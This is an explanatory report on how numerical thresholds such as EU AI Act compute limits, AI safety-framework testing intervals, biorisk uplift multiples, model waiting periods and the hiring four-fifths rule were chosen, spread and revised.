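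The threshold depended heavily on which models the Commission sampled. In that spring's consultation draft it was apparently 10^22, since Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives a third of it as about 3 × 10^21. The Commission explains in a footnote that its earlier sample included several models below 10^23, which it dropped as unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That is a fair reason, given that the Act is about models on the market, but removing those few models raised the threshold tenfold.

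The Commission allows exceptions to its 10^23 threshold. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. Few developers of large models will benefit from the first exception. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the threshold, and another 126 that may have.

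The two compute thresholds also count different kinds of computing. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computing that directly updates the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it also counts work such as generating private synthetic data. A developer may therefore have two correct compute totals for the same model.

### The one-third rule

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The Commission considers the company a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

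The Commission says it uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra text takes proportionally more operations, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. It does not explain why the fraction should be a third. It states only an "expectation" that this much further training will change a model significantly, and cites no experiment.

The one-third figure also predates the current rule. In the draft that Mason Hayes & Curran describe, the trigger was a third of the fixed compute threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission later changed it to a third of the compute used to train the original model. For someone modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, this raised the trigger about 600-fold, from about 3.3 × 10^21 operations to 2 × 10^24. If the fraction had come from evidence about how much retraining changes a model,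 it is hard to see how it could have been right for both rules.

The fixed thresholds remain as a fallback for a modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The modifier then uses a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For the model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, not knowing the total would lower the threshold from 2 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22.

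Suppose company A trains that model, company B modifies it using 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and company C then modifies B's version using 2.5 × 10^24.

| Step | Operations added | Running total | Share of A's original | Share of the model received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the model | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | – | – |
| B modifies it | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 25% |
| C modifies B's version | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 42% | exactly one third |

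B stays below a third, so it is not a provider on this test. C's position depends on which model is the "original". C is well over a third when measured against A's model, but exactly a third when measured against the version it received from B. The test requires more than a third, so C is a provider only on the first reading. The guidelines do not settle which reading is right. The first seems better, because B never became the provider of a new model, but C could argue for the second.

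The total is exactly 10^25, which does not trigger the presumption of systemic risk because that also requires exceeding the threshold. If C had used 2.6 × 10^24 instead, it would be a provider on either reading, and the total of 1.01 × 10^25 would trigger the presumption, because the Commission counts the computation used to produce any existing weights that a model starts from. C would then have to notify the Commission about a model for which it had done about a quarter of the training. Since estimates may be 30 per cent out, nobody could say with confidence which side of these thresholds the real figures fell on.

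The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications. If B and C were the same company, its two rounds would together use two thirds of the original compute, but it could present them as separate modifications and argue that the first did not count. There is another gap at the 10^25 threshold. If A had used 9 × 10^24 operations and B had added 2 × 10^24, the total would be above 10^25. But A's own model would be below the threshold and B would have used less than a third of A's compute, so on the numbers alone neither would have systemic-risk duties for the finished model. The Commission could close both gaps by looking beyond the figures. It could ask whether the model had in fact changed significantly or, in the second case, use its power to designate a model.

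The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third for now. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach.

### From guidance to legal advice

Summaries soon weakened or dropped those qualifications, although the law firm Slaughter and May kept the word "indicative". Freshfields, another law firm, wrote that above a third a significant change "is assumed". In Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), companies that use more than a third "become the provider of a new model". The European Commission did the same in its own *General FAQ*, which states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, so a reader would take an indicative sign for the rule.

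This is evidence that legal advice repeats the figure, but whether supplier agreements or model clauses contain it remains an open question. There are reasons to expect that they do. A customer that plans to retrain a model needs to know the original's training compute, and could ask the supplier to state it in the contract. A supplier that wants to remain the only provider could forbid modifications that use more than a third of that compute. If such clauses become common, a later change in the guidelines would not alter agreements already signed, unless they refer to whatever figure the Commission is using at the time.

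### Forecasts of how many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning published the most detailed forecast in April 2025. Their median estimate is that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They projected the world's computing for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one estimate of 3.4 and another of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
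2. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after.
3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Typically about 90 per cent goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, which itself takes between 5 and 50 per cent of the total.
4. They drew models at random from each size group until its computing ran out, counted how many were above each line, and repeated this a thousand times.

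The table gives the median number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build it. The 2024 figure is a better test, although they set the size of that year's largest model to match the database. They predicted 23 models, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch AI's count was 30, on course for the forecast range of 32 to 64 by December. A reliable count for late 2026 is harder to find, so the later rows remain forecasts. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory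 threshold a looming test*, reported in April only that "tens of models" would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

These are also counts of models, but the Act regulates providers. Some of the models will never go on sale in Europe, and one company may account for a dozen others. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice (the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*) had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. In July 2025 they warned that there might soon be hundreds of models above 10^25. Both could be true, since 15 companies that had released all 165 models in the median forecast would average 11 each. Clark's cost estimate is a better reason than these counts to expect more companies, because it shows how little money a run of 10^25 requires.

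### Why the line has not moved

The chairs asked the Commission to use its existing tools to raise the threshold, make the presumption quick to contest, or look for measures other than compute. According to Bertuzzi (2025), France and Germany also wanted the threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September.

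In October the Joint Research Centre (2025) released six outside studies on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In one, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think 10^25 also captures older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position, and it did not change the law.

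The following February, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's official text of the Act incorporates amendments up to 27 July and marks those the Omnibus made. Article 51 has no such mark and still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission seems not to have adopted a delegated act since.

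The rules became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission had the power to act and had been asked to use it. Part of the difficulty may be that there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues give two reasons to raise it: society adapts to what models can do, and regulators can examine only so many of them. The Act tells the Commission to follow the state of the art, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should track a fixed level of capability or a fixed position relative to the most advanced models.

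By 2026, raising the threshold had also become riskier than it seemed when Erben and colleagues proposed it. The code's chairs had named Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as an example of a model with systemic risk. If McCandlish is right that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, a European threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of them. The Commission could have designated them individually, but it would have had to justify each designation.

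## Testing intervals and waiting periods in AI company safety frameworks

Developers use their safety frameworks to set how often they test a model that keeps changing, while compute thresholds in statutes only determine which models the law covers. For a time, several developers' frameworks called for retesting whenever a model had grown by a factor of two, four or six.

### Why a framework needs an interval

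A serious test for dangerous abilities takes time, and the testers may have to train the model further to bring those abilities out, so a developer cannot test continuously. But if the developer waits too long, a model may go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic (2023) addressed this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that September, by promising to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and also every three months.

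Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. If a new method gets the same performance from half the operations, a run of 10^25 operations that uses it counts as 2 × 10^25. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable after its main training ends.

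Suppose a developer has just tested a model and then increases its effective compute a hundredfold. With an interval of four, it tests at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting point, and the next test would come at 256. That makes three rounds. With an interval of six, it tests at 6 and 36 times, and the next would come at 216, so there are only two. In general,

number of rounds = log(total increase) ÷ log(interval), rounded down,

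which gives 3.32 and 2.57 before rounding. The finished model is about 1.6 times past its last test in the first case and 2.8 times past it in the second.

Anthropic combined the fourfold testing interval with a safety buffer, aiming to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If models became dangerous at 6 × 10^26, the warning signs would appear at 10^26. In the worst case, the company would test a model just below 10^26, see no warning signs, and test again just below 4 × 10^26. The second test would detect the signs while the model was still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, so the company could continue training while the testers finished.

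This explains why the buffer should be larger than the interval, but Anthropic gave no reason for setting the interval at four and the buffer at six. It expected the interval to change and suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling.

### How the intervals spread

Other companies took up the idea with different numbers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which its DeepMind laboratory introduced in May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

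Google added that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. By the formula for training compute, if parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, six times the compute means about √6, or 2.45, times the parameters. Google did not give this conversion as its reason for choosing six.

Google's buffer was smaller than Anthropic's. Its framework required tests to give a warning before a model came within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability. With the same numbers as before, a model tested just below 10^26 might not be tested again until just below 6 × 10^26, when it would be very close to having the dangerous capability. Google would have a margin only if its tests gave a warning earlier than the framework required.

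There is good evidence that Google borrowed the general design from Anthropic. The first footnote in Google's framework links to Anthropic's policy, and both companies thanked METR, a non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, for its advice. Google probably borrowed the three-month interval too. The origin of the figure six is less certain. It matches Anthropic's buffer, but Google used it for the testing interval as well and may have wanted to test less often.

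The South Korean internet company NAVER used the same two numbers as Google. Under its first framework, NAVER would test its most advanced systems every three months, or when their performance had increased sixfold. CLOVA (2024), NAVER's AI business, explained that quarterly tests were meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a system and that a sixfold increase would bring the next test forward, but neither point explains why NAVER chose six. NAVER probably took both figures from Google, whose framework had appeared a few months before CLOVA's explanation, but the match alone does not prove it.

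If NAVER copied the sixfold figure, it applied it to performance instead of effective compute. Six times the effective compute does not make a model perform six times as well, and on many tests a sixfold improvement is impossible. A model that already answers 20 per cent of the questions correctly, for example, can improve at most fivefold. NAVER noted that developers could estimate performance from the computing used in training. This makes the rule workable but leaves out better algorithms, which effective compute was invented to include.

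METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Smaller developers can start from a template, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. METR warns at the top of the template that many details are "illustrative or placeholders", but a company that copies a single clause can easily omit the warning.

### How the companies revised them

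Anthropic has changed its own numbers more than once.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that triggers a new assessment | 4 times effective compute | 4 times effective compute | A model the company judges "significantly more capable" |
| Regular interval | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Safety buffer | 6 times effective compute | No fixed figure | No fixed figure |

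The first revision followed a missed deadline. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of its first year under the policy found it had completed its latest round of tests three days late. It said the extra days had improved the tests. Anthropic doubled the interval to six months, explaining in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that the three-month rule had pushed teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. The explanation is reasonable, though it came from the company that had to do the testing, and no outsider had to agree to the change.

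A more basic problem was that Anthropic had promised a sixfold buffer it could not measure. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and it concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It replaced the figure with informal forecasts of how further training would affect the results.

This revision kept the fourfold trigger, perhaps because it had caused less trouble. In the 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the training compute of leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year and algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, these give growth in effective compute of about 11.8-fold a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months and a sixfold increase nearly nine. A company that kept to the trend would usually reach its three-month deadline first, so the choice between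 four and six would rarely matter outside a large training run, which can go through several fourfold steps in a short time.

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed five tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, such as building a simple computer worm. The company called them "placeholders" and said they would almost certainly change. Its staff later replaced them with tests they considered better. In the same review, Anthropic listed this replacement among the cases in which it might have broken its own policy, because on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first, even for tasks labeled as placeholders.

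Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the main text of the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no fourfold trigger. A new public model needs its own risk analysis if Anthropic decides that the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. The 2024 policy used a similar phrase, "notably more capable", but gave a number with it. The new wording can cover improvements that effective compute misses, but it makes it harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic failed to do a required analysis.

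Anthropic's policy is also voluntary. Separate documents address legal duties that go beyond it, including some under California's SB 53, so an interval that appears only in the policy may have no legal force.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, also replaced the sixfold rule with a general intention to test the company's most powerful models regularly. It kept the idea of an "alert threshold" that flags a model for closer attention, and Google may still use a multiple internally. NAVER's second framework, published in 2026, concentrates on services instead of individual models. According to Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, the company moved from a single standard centred on performance to criteria that include context. A sixfold performance trigger would fit poorly with that approach.

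The multiples spread within months and then largely disappeared from the frameworks of the companies that had introduced them. They had little time to become standards, and each company could change its own. The 10^26 threshold has been harder to change because it is in a statute, whether people object to it because it is inconvenient or because they have learned something since it was set.

### The EU code of practice

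The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models could have kept the multiples in use for longer. Its third draft, from March 2025, gave a two- to fourfold increase in effective compute as an example of when to assess a model during training. The ends of that range match OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The drafters were writing for companies that already had frameworks, so they probably took the range from those frameworks, but the match is the only evidence.

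The final text, published that July, does not specify a multiple. Providers that sign the code must define and justify their own "trigger points" for lighter tests between full assessments, and may base them on time, training compute or the stage of development, among other things. A provider can still choose a factor of four but must defend the figure to the Commission's AI Office, a requirement Anthropic did not face in 2023.

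The code fixes one interval, requiring signatories to update their report on a model at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. There are some exceptions, for instance when nothing relevant has changed. Six months was also Anthropic's testing interval by then, but it is such a common reporting period that the match is only weak evidence that the drafters took the number from Anthropic.

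A company that wants to follow the code must still decide some details itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, offers sample wording and placeholder sections for the developer to complete. If many companies complete them by looking at one another's published frameworks, a common interval could return even though no EU official chose it.

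### Uplift multiples in the Claude Opus 4 trial

Companies also use multiples to interpret experiments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide whether the model could substantially help someone trying to obtain a biological weapon. The model's system card, the report that accompanies its release, describes a trial in which people without specialist training had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. A control group used only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had about eight to ten people, and outside graders marked the plans against a detailed list of steps.

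The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic reported the ratio of the two scores, called the "uplift", as 2.53. It considered that an uplift of 2.8 or less would add minimal risk and one of 5 or more would add significant risk. According to the system card, these thresholds were based on simple quantitative modelling of the threat, so they were estimates and not established limits.

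Those thresholds put the model in the lowest category, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for stronger protection and released the model under the stricter safeguards that its policy calls ASL-3. It had good reason not to rely on this classification, because the card gives an uncertainty of 13 percentage points either way for both averages. At the extremes, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), a range that includes both thresholds.

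The upper threshold, an uplift of five times, was also impossible to reach in this trial, however dangerous the model was. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. The threshold might have worked with a weaker control group or a harder task, but an auditor who copied "five times" into another trial without checking the control group's score could again set a threshold that no model can reach.

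Anthropic treated its number as one piece of evidence and took the more cautious course. Provisional numbers should be used this way, but Anthropic was free to choose the less cautious course.

### Waiting periods

The numbers now under discussion are mostly periods of time. A testing interval sets when a developer examines a model, while a waiting period delays the use or release of a finished model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research, because each model speeds up work on the next. Gould and Bostock quote him as saying the wait would act as "a control rod" and keep this loop from "accelerating out of control". Control rods slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor and can be inserted to any depth, so the comparison explains why a company should wait but not whether it should wait 60 days or 600.

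Anthropic itself has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though the wording allows safety research. Anthropic describes the wait as "an experiment" and "a first small step" in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Two weeks would not have been enough for the full round of tests in the 2024 policy, which allowed about a month, but 14 days is not necessarily wrong for Anthropic's stated purpose of slowing the loop.

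Gould and Bostock tested the periods against that purpose, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait, but it remains modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and the 60-day wait about 2.1. If this ratio keeps falling as waits get longer, a one-year delay would need a wait of more than 170 days. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had written of the value of gaining "an extra year or two", which is much more than either period would gain in this model. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how much AI contributes to research, but it is the only published calculation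 so far that connects these periods to an outcome.

Other critics think the figures are on the wrong scale. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for many years of slowdown and an international agreement. These responses repeat the figures to attack them, but repetition can still help establish a number, because once people are arguing over whether 60 days is enough, they define other proposals relative to it.

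The 14-day wait has one feature of a de facto standard, since Anthropic has promised to act on it, but it has little backing in the company's rules. On 2 December, two days after the announcement, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current. Changes to that policy need the board's approval and an entry in a public changelog. A promise made only in an essay by the chief executive lacks that protection, so Anthropic could end the experiment more quietly than it could amend the policy.

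The US government also has a 30-day figure. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The early access is evidently meant to let officials examine a model before the public can use it. The reason they need 30 days is harder to find out, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

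Amodei's period starts when training ends and limits what a company may do internally, while the order's is counted back from the release date and doesn't restrict internal use. A company could give officials the full 30 days and use the model to build its successor in the meantime. The order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, but Lawfare's title suggests how it might become the usual period. If companies come to believe that they need the government's approval to release a model, they will probably plan for the full 30 days, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

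## The four-fifths rule in audits of hiring algorithms

American officials and employers have used the four-fifths rule for about fifty years, whereas the growth multiples in AI companies' safety frameworks lasted less than three. Under the rule, a hiring process needs a closer look if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The agencies that adopted it called it a rule of thumb and attached exceptions. Programmers later built the 80 per cent figure into software for testing algorithms, mostly without the exceptions. Researchers and lawyers now compare the results of New York City's audits of hiring software with this figure, although the city's law sets no pass mark.

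### From California to the Uniform Guidelines

In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, the state's anti-discrimination agency, convened a panel of specialists in employment testing. The state guidelines that followed in 1972 included an 80 per cent test. Dan Biddle, a consultant who wrote a handbook on the subject, describes the figure as a compromise between panel members who wanted 70 per cent and those who wanted 90. Biddle says the panel would have preferred a statistical test, but the staff enforcing the guidelines could not have carried one out.

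Four federal bodies adopted the rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* lists them as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission. Under the Guidelines, the agencies will "generally" regard a rate below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. Both terms refer to a practice that formally treats everyone alike but excludes one group more than others.

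A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In 1979 the agencies explained that they intended the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. The EEOC has since repeated in its guidance that the rule is "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

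### Two worked cases

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, however. A standard test compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would cause:

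z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if z is above 1.96. The small employer's z is 0.12 ÷ 0.070, or about 1.7, so the difference is not significant.

Now suppose a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women.

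| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.76 | Fails | about 1.7 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Passes | about 11 |

The large employer's gap would almost never arise by chance. If both employers had selected women at the same rate as men, the large one would have selected 800 more women and the small one 12 more. The small employer could have passed the four-fifths rule by selecting two more women.

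An official applying the exceptions could set aside the small employer's case and pursue the large employer's, while a program that only compares the ratio with 0.8 would flag the small employer and clear the large one.

Replacing the rule with a significance test would create the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50 and 49.4 per cent, the difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.7), although the impact ratio is almost 0.99. This is a good reason for the Guidelines to include practical significance too.

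### How the exceptions dropped out of the software

In 2015 Feldman and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, turned the rule into a formula. They called the result "disparate impact", which is also the name of the whole body of law to which the rule belongs. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, reconstruct what had to change between the Guidelines and the formula:

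1. A low ratio went from being evidence that agencies would generally consider to being the definition of disparate impact.
2. The rule's scope grew from employment decisions to any decision with a good and a bad outcome.
3. Any characteristic that divides people into two groups could take the place of race, sex or ethnic group.
4. The majority became the group for comparison, where the Guidelines use the group with the highest rate.

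The fourth change can reverse a result. If an employer selects 50 per cent of a minority and 30 per cent of the majority, the Guidelines' ratio is 0.6 and the process fails. Under the formula, the ratio is 50 divided by 30, or 1.67, and the process passes.

Watkins and colleagues also point out that the result depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. A lenient test that passes 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but it rejects members of the second group five times as often as members of the first.

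Critics mainly object that people mistake the four-fifths rule for the law. A court first has to choose a population for comparison, which in a case about firefighters in Brooklyn might be the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. The court then looks for a statistically significant difference and a cause. Even if it finds both, the employer can defend the practice as necessary to the business, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

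It is easy to mistake the four-fifths rule for the definition of disparate impact. In *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Wright and colleagues (2024) cite criticism of the rule and call its threshold arbitrary. Their glossary nevertheless describes disparate impact as in practice "largely defined by/identical to the four-fifths rule".

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues examined seven software packages for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80 per cent threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to several other measures, including false positive rates, which concern a model's errors rather than whom it selects. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. The hiring-software company pymetrics called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" in the documentation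 for its Audit-AI package.

Programmers had downloaded the four free packages more than 600,000 times. More than half of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only package that suggested no threshold, so the total overstates how widely the threshold spread. Even so, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and taken the 80 per cent figure from IBM's package.

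Researchers still treat 0.8 as a reference point. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a new auditing method as compatible with the four-fifths rule. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists the four-fifths rule, New York City's impact ratios and Aequitas's thresholds as examples of established auditing. All three have the same origin, since Aequitas took its thresholds from the four-fifths rule and the city took its ratio from federal practice.

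### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

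The city set no minimum, though it could have made 0.8 a pass mark, as payment-card security contracts do with a vulnerability score. Under its guidance, employers need not stop using a tool with poor results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, find that the rules also let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor whose client asks whether 0.78 is acceptable will probably turn to the federal four-fifths rule.

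Many hiring tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. Under the city's first draft of the rule, auditors would have compared the groups' average scores. Under the final rule, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that both methods can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

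Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The published audit would still correctly report a ratio of 1 under the city's formula, and applicants could not learn about the disparity in interviews from it.

### What employers published

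In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the team had obtained 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect other parts of the job market.

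No one can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially" assists a decision. Two companies can use the same tool and reach different answers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders who find no audit cannot know whether the employer was required to publish one.

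Excluding duplicates, the 18 reports came to 13, which contained 386 impact ratios. Only nine ratios were below 0.8. Either the tools treat groups fairly evenly or employers with bad results keep them private. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

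This is the best evidence that 0.8 affects what employers do, but it is indirect, because they may fear publishing any low ratio, whatever the threshold. A cluster of results just above 0.8 would be a more specific sign that companies were selecting data or adjusting tools to reach that number.

The auditors' remarks came from interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. The study does not report how many auditors treat 0.8 as a pass mark, but it does show how much an auditor can influence the ratio before comparing it with any threshold. One interviewee said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules prohibit.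 One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor's role is. Some only calculated the results and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, certified that someone else had done the audit properly, or advised clients on how to fix problems, and an auditor who also sells advice has a reason to keep the client happy.

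Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This result may be close to the earlier finding of nine ratios in 386, because Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, half of the reports would contain at least one that did. From the same data, a vendor could say that 98 per cent of its results pass and a critic could say that half of the audits fail.

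Missing data make the threshold still harder to apply. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 30 applicants is unknown. If all 30 were women and the employer rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 130 and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 30 were women and the employer selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.15.

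Using this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, 28 per cent of the ratios could still be on either side of 0.8.

The law allows test data when there is not enough historical data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. A large enough set of random scores will tend to produce ratios near 1 for any tool.

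The published labels implied more certainty than the data supported. One dashboard showed every result in green, although it was based entirely on test data. One auditor recorded whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which an impact ratio cannot establish at any threshold.

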